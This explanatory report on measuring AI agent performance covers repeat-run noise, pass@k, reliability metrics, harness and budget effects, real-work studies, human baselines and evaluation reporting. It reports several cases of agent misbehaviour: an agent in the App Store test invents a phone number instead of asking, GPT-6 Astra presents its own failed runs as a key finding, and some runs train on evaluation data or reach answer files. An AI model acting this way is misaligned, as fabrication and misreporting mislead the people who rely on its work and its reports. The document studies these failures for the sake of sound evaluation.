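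The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. Identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so chance affected a single run's score more than the choice of pairing did. When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the harnesses apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Upgrading to a larger model clearly raised the average over about 150 runs, but someone who ran each model once would see the larger model score lower 28% of the time.

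These figures come from one task with a continuous score, so they don't transfer to benefit claims. Despite the noise, every agent that followed the task's data rules in the runs of the original six pairings improved on the program it started from. But three runs is a common number in agent research, and many evaluations use fewer. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 107 planning and scheduling tasks, and ran all but one combination only once. The top two passed 38 and 37 tasks, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one over the other.

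### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarize what happens over repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With one attempt they are the same, and pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. If an agent has a chance p of passing a task, and its attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>

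The evaluator calculates these for each task and averages over the tasks. Three very different agents could all have Agent A's score of 72%:

| Agent's behavior on the 50 claims | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% chance on every claim | 72% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| Always passes 26, never passes 4, passes the other 20 half the time | 72% | 92% | 52% |
| Always passes the same 36 | 72% | 72% | 72% |

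The agency can't tell from one run which of these agents it is buying. The third is by far the easiest to work with, because officers can learn which claims to handle themselves.

In practice p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from the runs they have. Suppose Agent A passes a claim in 7 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 21 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 8%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because only three runs failed and any five must include a pass. Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power would give 17% for pass^5, but this method overestimates on average because it treats an uncertain rate as exact.

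Bjarnason and colleagues report pass@5 and pass^5 for agents they ran ten times. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). For Devstral-2, a stronger model in a different harness, the corresponding figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, its pass^5 would be about 10% rather than 49.1%, so much of its success came from tasks that it solved nearly every time.

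Retries helped less on SaaS-Bench. Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task, and the best attempt scored on average about 8 points higher than a single attempt. These scores include credit for partly finished work. No model fully completed more than 4% of the tasks in the main test, so on most tasks a retry led to more progress without finishing the task.

The agency processes each claim once, so an agent with a 72% pass rate will make mistakes on about 28% of claims, whether or not it is consistent. A pass^8 of 7% does not mean that the agent will get 93% of claims wrong. Pass^k is useful for showing whether identical claimants would get identical decisions and whether anyone could learn where the agent fails.

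pass@k, for its part, is only useful if someone can recognize the successful attempt. A programmer can often run the tests. A benefits officer faced with eight different decisions on a claim has no answer key, and checking them all may take longer than doing the work. Picking the attempt with the best score also has a risk. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of their 312 runs had broken the data rules, for instance by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Once they rejected such runs, keeping the best of three gave a modest but dependable improvement, mostly by protecting against a bad run.

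### Measuring an agent's reliability

pass^k covers only one side of dependable behavior. Rabanser and colleagues split each of their four dimensions into more specific measures, twelve in all:

| Dimension | Measures | A question for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time | Does the same claim get the same decision every time? |
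| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when instructions are reworded | What happens if the records database times out? |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Does the agent know which decisions an officer should check? |
| Safety | Obeying rules; severity of harm | Does it verify identity before paying, and how bad are its errors? |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reported 72% confidence on every claim and was right on 72% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but officers would have no idea which claims to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence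 and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent how confident it was after it finished. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*. The final version covers 15 models.

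Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning the same. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

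Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers say that each new model is clearly more accurate, but that reliability still has not kept pace. They also report that on GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor. The dashboard covers only models released up to mid-2026.

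Its pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give these results for the airline tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Consistency is desirable only if an agent usually succeeds. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.2 because it fails most tasks every time.

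### How much to trust the reliability scores

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the gains are measured. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 percentage points, while overall reliability rose by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But reliability started closer to perfect, so it had less room to rise. GPT-5.5 closed 48% of its predecessor's gap to perfect accuracy and 42% of its gap to perfect reliability, so by this measure reliability lagged only slightly. Outcome consistency lagged more, with only about a sixth of its gap closed.

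Part of the overall score also follows accuracy almost by definition. The dashboard's predictability score is the Brier score, scaled so that higher is better. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a squared gap between confidence and outcome of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its score equals its accuracy. If such an agent becomes more accurate, its predictability score rises even though it still can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The true gains in reliability may therefore be even smaller than the overall scores suggest.

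The measure of outcome consistency has changed since the first version. Four readers pointed out that a statistical error in the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. For a task that the agent passes in a share p of its runs, the measure is now (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them pass. The new formula is reasonable, but it overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that passes or fails at random would average 0.2 instead of 0. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents with the same number of runs per task.

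The researchers also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA tasks in a file on the test computer and on public websites. They blocked access to both for the final version.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, strongly recommends the study but raises several objections. Equal weights make little sense for a bank, where a harmful error matters far more than an unpredictable running cost. Agents' reports of their own confidence can change with the wording of the question. A language model judges how harmful the errors are, and nobody has established how reliable its judgments are. Several of the twelve measures may overlap, so the overall score could count the same strength twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the subjective choices and the problem with the judge. They keep safety out of the overall score because a good average could otherwise obscure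 a rare disaster.

A more basic objection is that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, because an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that for high-stakes work without supervision, this would require accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999%. They concede that reliability may be improving fast in absolute terms, and that it would reach 100% in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

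For a public buyer, the individual measures are more useful than the total. The agency can reword its 50 claims, run them again and count how many decisions change, even if it has no theory of overall reliability.

### What the harness changes

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and warn that others could produce quite different results. The ten-run averages from Bjarnason and colleagues show how different:

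| Model | In nano-agent | In R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

In nano-agent, a simple harness that the researchers wrote themselves, Devstral-2 scores about twice as high as DeepSWE-preview. In R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it, the two models score about the same. A 29-point difference between averages of ten runs is too large to be due to chance. Someone who saw the results from only one harness would have a confident but misleading view of how the models compare.

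Smaller settings, such as temperature, also affect scores. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to make the test more repeatable would have lowered the score by about a third without improving repeatability.

The rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench came from both a new harness and repairs to the test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a cleaner experiment, in which a researcher changed only how the harness managed the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. The number of programming tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. They also cite a study of seven models in three harnesses, in which the harness affected cost much more than success. In the programming experiment, the researcher deliberately set a tight limit on text, which may be why the harness mattered so much there.

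The effect of a harness also depends on the model inside it. In the flight task, switching to the larger model raised the score by 0.0152 in one harness but only 0.0055 in another. A vendor that advertises a better model may therefore deliver less improvement than a competitor using the same model. Prices can differ even more. The researchers estimated from list prices that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in one harness and $1.86 in another, mainly because the first could reuse text that the server had already processed.

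Written guidance is also part of the harness. In their main test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 general instructions for planning problems, and it passed 38 of 107 tasks, compared with 42 without the instructions. With them, it did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. These are single runs, so a difference of four tasks may be noise, and the researchers present the comparison only as descriptive. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more help always raises the score.

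### Token budgets and computing resources

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (units of text) an agent may read and write in a task, because tokens cost money. An agent with a larger budget can try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where agents attempt long attacks. The largest gain from a tenfold increase in the token budget was 59%. This gain is relative, so an agent that had completed 10 steps of an attack would complete about 16. Anyone who can pay for more tokens can get this kind of improvement without a better model.

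The agents that do the most work aren't necessarily the best. On SaaS-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 324 steps per task and earned 23% of the available points, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 175 steps and earned 44%. These figures compare different models, each working in its own way, whereas the Institute's result is about giving the same model more room to work.

Time and memory limits make a score depend partly on the computers used in the test. ORAgentBench gives an agent 45 minutes to work on a problem, then runs the agent's program for up to five minutes. On a faster processor, the same program can examine more possible schedules and may find one good enough to pass. If the model's server is busy, the agent gets less done in its 45 minutes. A program that needs more memory than the test computer has will crash, and the grader will record a failure that more memory would have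 prevented.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reduced this problem by limiting processor time instead of clock time and using identical machines for repeated runs. They still couldn't control the companies that hosted the models, which can change the software or the load on their servers at any time. The agency will have the same difficulty with any agent that runs on a vendor's servers, so it should alternate between Agents A and B during testing. If it tests A on Monday and B on Friday, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the agents or the days.

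### Strong elicitation or typical conditions

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. Evaluators can improve the harness, raise the budget, rewrite the instructions and allow more attempts. How much elicitation is appropriate depends on what the score will be used for.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether criminals could use a model to break into a company's network. Criminals can choose the best available harness, pay for more tokens and keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a single-attempt test will usually record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts (pass@50) is 92%. A weak harness or a small budget also makes the model look safer than it is. The regulator therefore needs a test that uses strong elicitation, is scored by pass@k, and has a budget at least as large as a serious attacker's.

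Even with strong elicitation, a score can mislead in either direction. Real attempts may not be independent, and a few failed break-ins could alert the company's security staff, so pass@50 may overstate the danger. A low score after extensive effort only means that these evaluators found no way to succeed. Someone may later build a better harness, as the results for Devstral-2 suggest.

The benefits agency mainly wants to know how an agent will perform in everyday use. It should test the product as the vendor will deliver it, with the budget it is willing to pay for and with claims in claimants' own words. One attempt per claim gives the expected number of errors, and repeat runs show how consistent the decisions are. If a vendor reached 72% by making eight attempts at each claim and using the answer key to keep the best, the agent will not achieve that score in service.

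Strong elicitation would also be a mistake if it meant tuning the agent to the 50 test claims, because the score would rise but the agent might do no better on new claims.

The agency does have one question like the regulator's, because some applicants will submit a false claim, reword it when the agent refuses, and try again until it pays. They need only one success. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their robustness measures, so a high score on those measures is not evidence that an agent can resist such applicants. To test this, the agency should give skilled people time to try to fool the agent and count how many false claims they eventually get through.

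## Comparing benchmark scores with performance on real work

Even a score based on sound tasks, a fair grader and many repeat runs can be a poor guide to live claims. Researchers check a score's external validity in three main ways. They give agents work that somebody once paid for and grade the results, measure what happens when people use agents in their jobs, or set an agent a task in the outside world and watch it closely. Tabassi and colleagues say that predicting real-world performance still needs research, and they recommend controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users.

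### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects that professionals had already completed. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They excluded work that a standard test can't handle, such as local photography, projects that involve talking to the client, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser. That left 43 categories. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each, and added a few dozen projects from other sources. After several rounds of review, the final set covered 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

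An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

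In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Many of the failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, or a video of 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The rate has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

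The middle figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model. Anthropic published the last figure when it released Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Chance can't explain this rise. With 240 projects, the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 5% for the first score and from 35% to 48% for the last. But the Center for AI Safety also used stronger harnesses in mid-2026, so the models weren't the only thing that changed. Small differences within one round mean little. In October 2025, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each 0.4 percentage points behind Manus, a difference of one project.

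Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers audited the work that evaluators had passed, which guards against false passes but not false failures. They expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex.

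The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. A benefits agency should look for the same pattern, since an AI agent that handles mainly simple claims leaves officers with the slow ones.

The projects are real, but they are tidier than most jobs because each comes with a complete brief and the files needed to do it. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, is less tidy. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, its agents typically work among many files and applications that are irrelevant to the task. Neither setup tests whether an agent can phone a claimant and find out why a payslip is missing.

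### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organization can also test agents on its own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) scored the results against the rubric they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores of the six models, at 65% each.

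An agent that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the items it satisfies may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and run the experiment again.

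Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

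Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Models with quite different strengths can tie on a combined index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that the previous versions also had different strengths. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind it on software engineering.

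There are two reasons to interpret Epoch's results cautiously. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two tasks can account for much of a 17-point gap. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If an organization drops each task that AI learns to do, no model will pass any that remain, however much work AI has taken over.

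Models also rank differently on tasks from other fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. They chose the fields in which they expect advanced AI to matter most and deliberately left out government. The benefits agency therefore can't tell from either ranking which model to prefer.

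### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software benchmarks can be checked more directly against real work, because their tasks come from real projects and the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, can review an agent's work. In March 2026, METR reported that four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified had reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were badly written.

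Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. They accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, even though their projects had already adopted all of them. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A human programmer whose change is rejected gets comments and tries again, whereas the agents had one attempt. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the result does show that work can pass the tests without being ready to use. In the benefits agency, the senior officers who sign decision letters have a role like the maintainers'. The agency could ask two or three of these officers whether they would have signed each of Agent A's 36 passes.

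### What happens when people use AI

Most agents will work alongside people for some time, so a buyer also needs to know whether people get more done with them. METR tested this in a randomized trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI where they expected it to help, and the tasks done with AI would not have been comparable to those done without it.

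The programmers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: about 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A pilot that only asks officers whether an agent saves them time could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

The finding is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do some work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore lost many of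 the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR decided to redesign it. The benefits agency would have less trouble finding officers willing to work without the agent if it ran its trial before the rollout.

A test score can't replace such a trial, because the time saved depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to process a claim by hand and redoes the 28% of claims that Agent A gets wrong. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average time per claim is 15 + 0.28 × 40, or about 26 minutes, which saves about a third of the officer's time. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is about 41 minutes, and the agent slows the office down even though its score is still 72%. The calculation assumes that the officer catches every mistake, which a trial could check by having a second officer review the finished claims.

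### Open-world evaluations

Some tasks are too long and messy to turn into a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for testing agents on a few such tasks, in what they call open-world evaluations. An agent typically works on a single task that would take a person days or weeks, often with real users or services. People may step in when something unrelated to the test blocks the agent, such as a website's puzzle for keeping out bots. Afterwards, experts read the agent's logs closely instead of reducing the result to a score. Earlier examples include agents that built a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) and one that ran a small office shop with real customers and money.

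Kapoor and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in how it handled certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review than in its programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The whole task cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

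People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. An automatic grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a pass. It would have missed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, which is recorded in the logs. The agent had asked for help with the login details, so the researchers couldn't predict when it would ask and when it would invent. In a benefits office, an agent that invents a missing date of birth is far more dangerous than one that stops and asks. Apple also approved the app despite its faults, including a sound switch that did nothing.

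The researchers had told the agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that this hardly matters in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so. But they had also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because even an agent with a 20% success rate on this task could have produced it. Open-world evaluations therefore can't rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They are also hard to repeat because the internet keeps changing, and an agent tested next year may find this year's solution online. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss things. Deciding which obstacles were the agent's fault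 takes judgment, and often only the experimenters have written about the result.

A single success is still useful to someone who needs to know what is possible. App stores may soon receive many submissions from agents, and the researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published. A regulator can act on such a warning without knowing whether the success rate is 20% or 90%. The benefits agency could similarly follow two or three complicated claims from application to payment and read every step. It would learn how the agent goes wrong, but it would need a larger sample to estimate how often.

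### What a fair human baseline needs

To judge whether 72% is good, the agency still needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines against a checklist in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, although developers often describe models as "super-human". They also recommend how evaluators should design, carry out and report a baseline.

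The most important decision is which people to compare the agent with. The agency wants to know how Agent A compares with the officers who would otherwise do the work, so it should pick officers at random from those who handle such claims. Volunteers are likely to be keener than average, and trainees would make the agent look better than it is.

The officers then need the same files, rules and grader as the agent, and access to their usual systems. Their time limit should reflect the job. If an officer normally spends 40 minutes on a claim and the test allows 10, the baseline will mostly measure the effect of rushing. Officers may also rush through fictional claims if they get nothing for careful work.

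The agency should test more than one officer. Suppose ten officers each process the 50 claims and score between 68% and 94%, with an average of 82%. Agent A would then be worse than the average officer but better than the weakest. If the agency had tested only one officer, it might have concluded that Agent A was better or worse than officers in general, depending on which one it tested. It should also report how it chose the officers, how long they took and whether any dropped out. Leaving out people who failed a task can change the result considerably, as METR's time horizons illustrate.

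A human baseline also keeps readers from judging agents against a standard that people don't meet. The maintainers accepted 68% of human fixes, and without that figure a reader would compare the agents with a perfect score. The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem because it compares an agent's work with finished work that one professional chose to submit as a sample. A second freelancer with the same brief would probably not match that work every time, so human performance on the index is likely to be somewhat below 100%.

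### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Scores often overstate how useful an agent will be. Kapoor and colleagues give a general reason: if a task is precise enough to grade automatically, it is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, offers some evidence. It wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, OpenAI's public collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and compared models on the two sets:

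| Model | Public tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the new ones. Every score fell on the new tasks, perhaps because they are harder, but that would not so easily explain why some scores fell twice as much as others. One possible reason is that some developers had tuned their models to the public tasks. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate, but a buyer can guard against such tuning in the same way, by writing new tasks and keeping them private.

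Success at well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on open-ended ones. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The comparison covers only one paper, and the bar was high because that paper was a successful one.

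Scores can also be too low. A benchmark has to run hundreds of tasks, so its designers usually keep the budget for each one small. An agent may also fail because of a website's bot check or a usage limit, and weak elicitation lowers scores too. On the job, an agent may improve with practice. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that if AI can learn from repeated attempts, a test before release can't establish the most it will be able to do.

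The simplest reason people underestimate agents is that they rely on old results. On November 8, 2026, a reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index as evidence that the best agent could do 2.5% of freelance projects. That figure was a year old, and the best published result had been about 16% for months. The next day, Anthropic published the 41.3% result. Citing METR's first productivity trial to argue that AI slows programmers down is the same mistake.

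### Do benchmarks still track progress?

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, comes close to recommending that buyers ignore traditional benchmarks. Roig's company, Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 model configurations on routine office jobs, such as searching files and querying databases, and found that rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. However, most of the models were small and are now old, and the office jobs were also an artificial test, with 19 types of question. The study shows that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not which is closer to real work.

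Over longer periods, the evidence suggests that benchmark scores track performance on real work. Models' scores on standard tests rose through 2025 and 2026, and so did their performance in most of the studies above. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The programmers METR studied were slower with AI at first, but later were probably faster with it. In October 2025, every agent failed nearly every freelance project, but evaluators who compared the agents' work side by side generally preferred that of newer models. In Epoch's October round, the two models that did best on its staff's tasks were also at or near the top of its benchmark index.

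These trends suggest that the improvement on benchmarks did not come only from training for the test. They don't prove that benchmark scores predict performance on real work precisely, because almost any two measures of AI would have risen together over those two years.

Benchmark scores can track progress over time well and still be poor at ranking rival models. Suppose that a benchmark score differs from a model's true success rate at some job by a random error, typically 5 points in either direction. If two models' scores are 30 points apart, as may happen with models released two years apart, the one with the higher score is almost certainly better at the job. If their scores are 3 points apart, the higher-scoring model is better only about two times in three. Benchmarks are therefore least informative for the choice buyers usually face, which is among the current leading models, whose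 scores are close together.

The agency could have used public benchmarks to help rule out products that are a generation behind, but not to choose between two current rivals such as Agents A and B. To make that choice, it would have to give both agents the same live claims and have an officer review every decision before it takes effect.

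## What an evaluation report should disclose

Outsiders can check a score for errors only if the evaluator publishes enough about the test. "Agent A passes 72% of benefit claims" leaves out how many claims the test included, who chose them, which version of the agent took the test and who judged whether it passed.

### What a report needs to contain

The list below combines the contents of several published standards and adds the question of who paid for the test.

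| What to report | What can go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| The claim that the test is meant to support, and what result would count against it | A narrow result used as evidence of a broad ability, or a standard lowered after the scores came in |
| The tasks: how many, of what kinds, and how the evaluator chose them | Tasks that are easier or tidier than real work |
| The exact system: model version, harness, tools, settings, safeguards and test dates | Differences between the product tested and the product for sale |
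| The budget and the number of attempts at each task | A low score due to a small budget, or a high one that took many tries |
| The grading method, and how often the grader agreed with experts | False passes and false failures |
| The number of complete runs | A lucky or unlucky run |
| Confidence intervals, and what they cover | A lead that may be due to chance |
| Baselines, such as people's scores and the score of an agent that does nothing | A high score on tasks that anyone could pass |
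| Results left out, and why | A vendor publishing only its best results |
| Transcripts, or a sample of them | Cheating, and harmful failures that an average conceals |
| Known limits, and disagreements about what the result means | Use of the score where it doesn't apply |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and what the vendor saw beforehand | Conflicts of interest |

An evaluation report should first state the claim being tested, because the claim determines how to run the test. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a system can do something when evaluators draw out its best performance, that it does better than another system under the same conditions, and that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack. If Agent A's vendor tuned the harness for weeks to reach 72%, the score may support a claim about what Agent A can do at its best, but it doesn't support a comparison with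 Agent B unless B's vendor had the same chance to tune its harness.

A report should also state which results would count against its claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they set those criteria before the test.

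A benchmark's name often isn't enough to identify the tasks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, cite a report that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH". They traced the figure to the advanced section of MATH-500, only one benchmark in the MATH family. Developers also modify benchmarks. Before testing its o3 model, OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology test, open-ended. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can't interpret the score without knowing exactly what changed.

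In *Best Practice*, which does not cover agent evaluations, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) recommends recording the company that hosts the model, the model version, the version of the test code and all the settings. NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, because some hosts compress the model or limit how much text it can read at once. The report should also describe any safeguards, since refusals can make a model look less capable than it is.

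The report should also say whether anyone adjusted the agent's instructions while looking at the test tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five tasks for experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. With 50 claims, that would leave 10 to 15 for the score, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either side. The agency would do better to write separate claims for tuning.

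If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI recommends describing it as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do. It also recommends considering the expected cost of each success. An attack with a low success rate can still be a serious threat. If it works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average.

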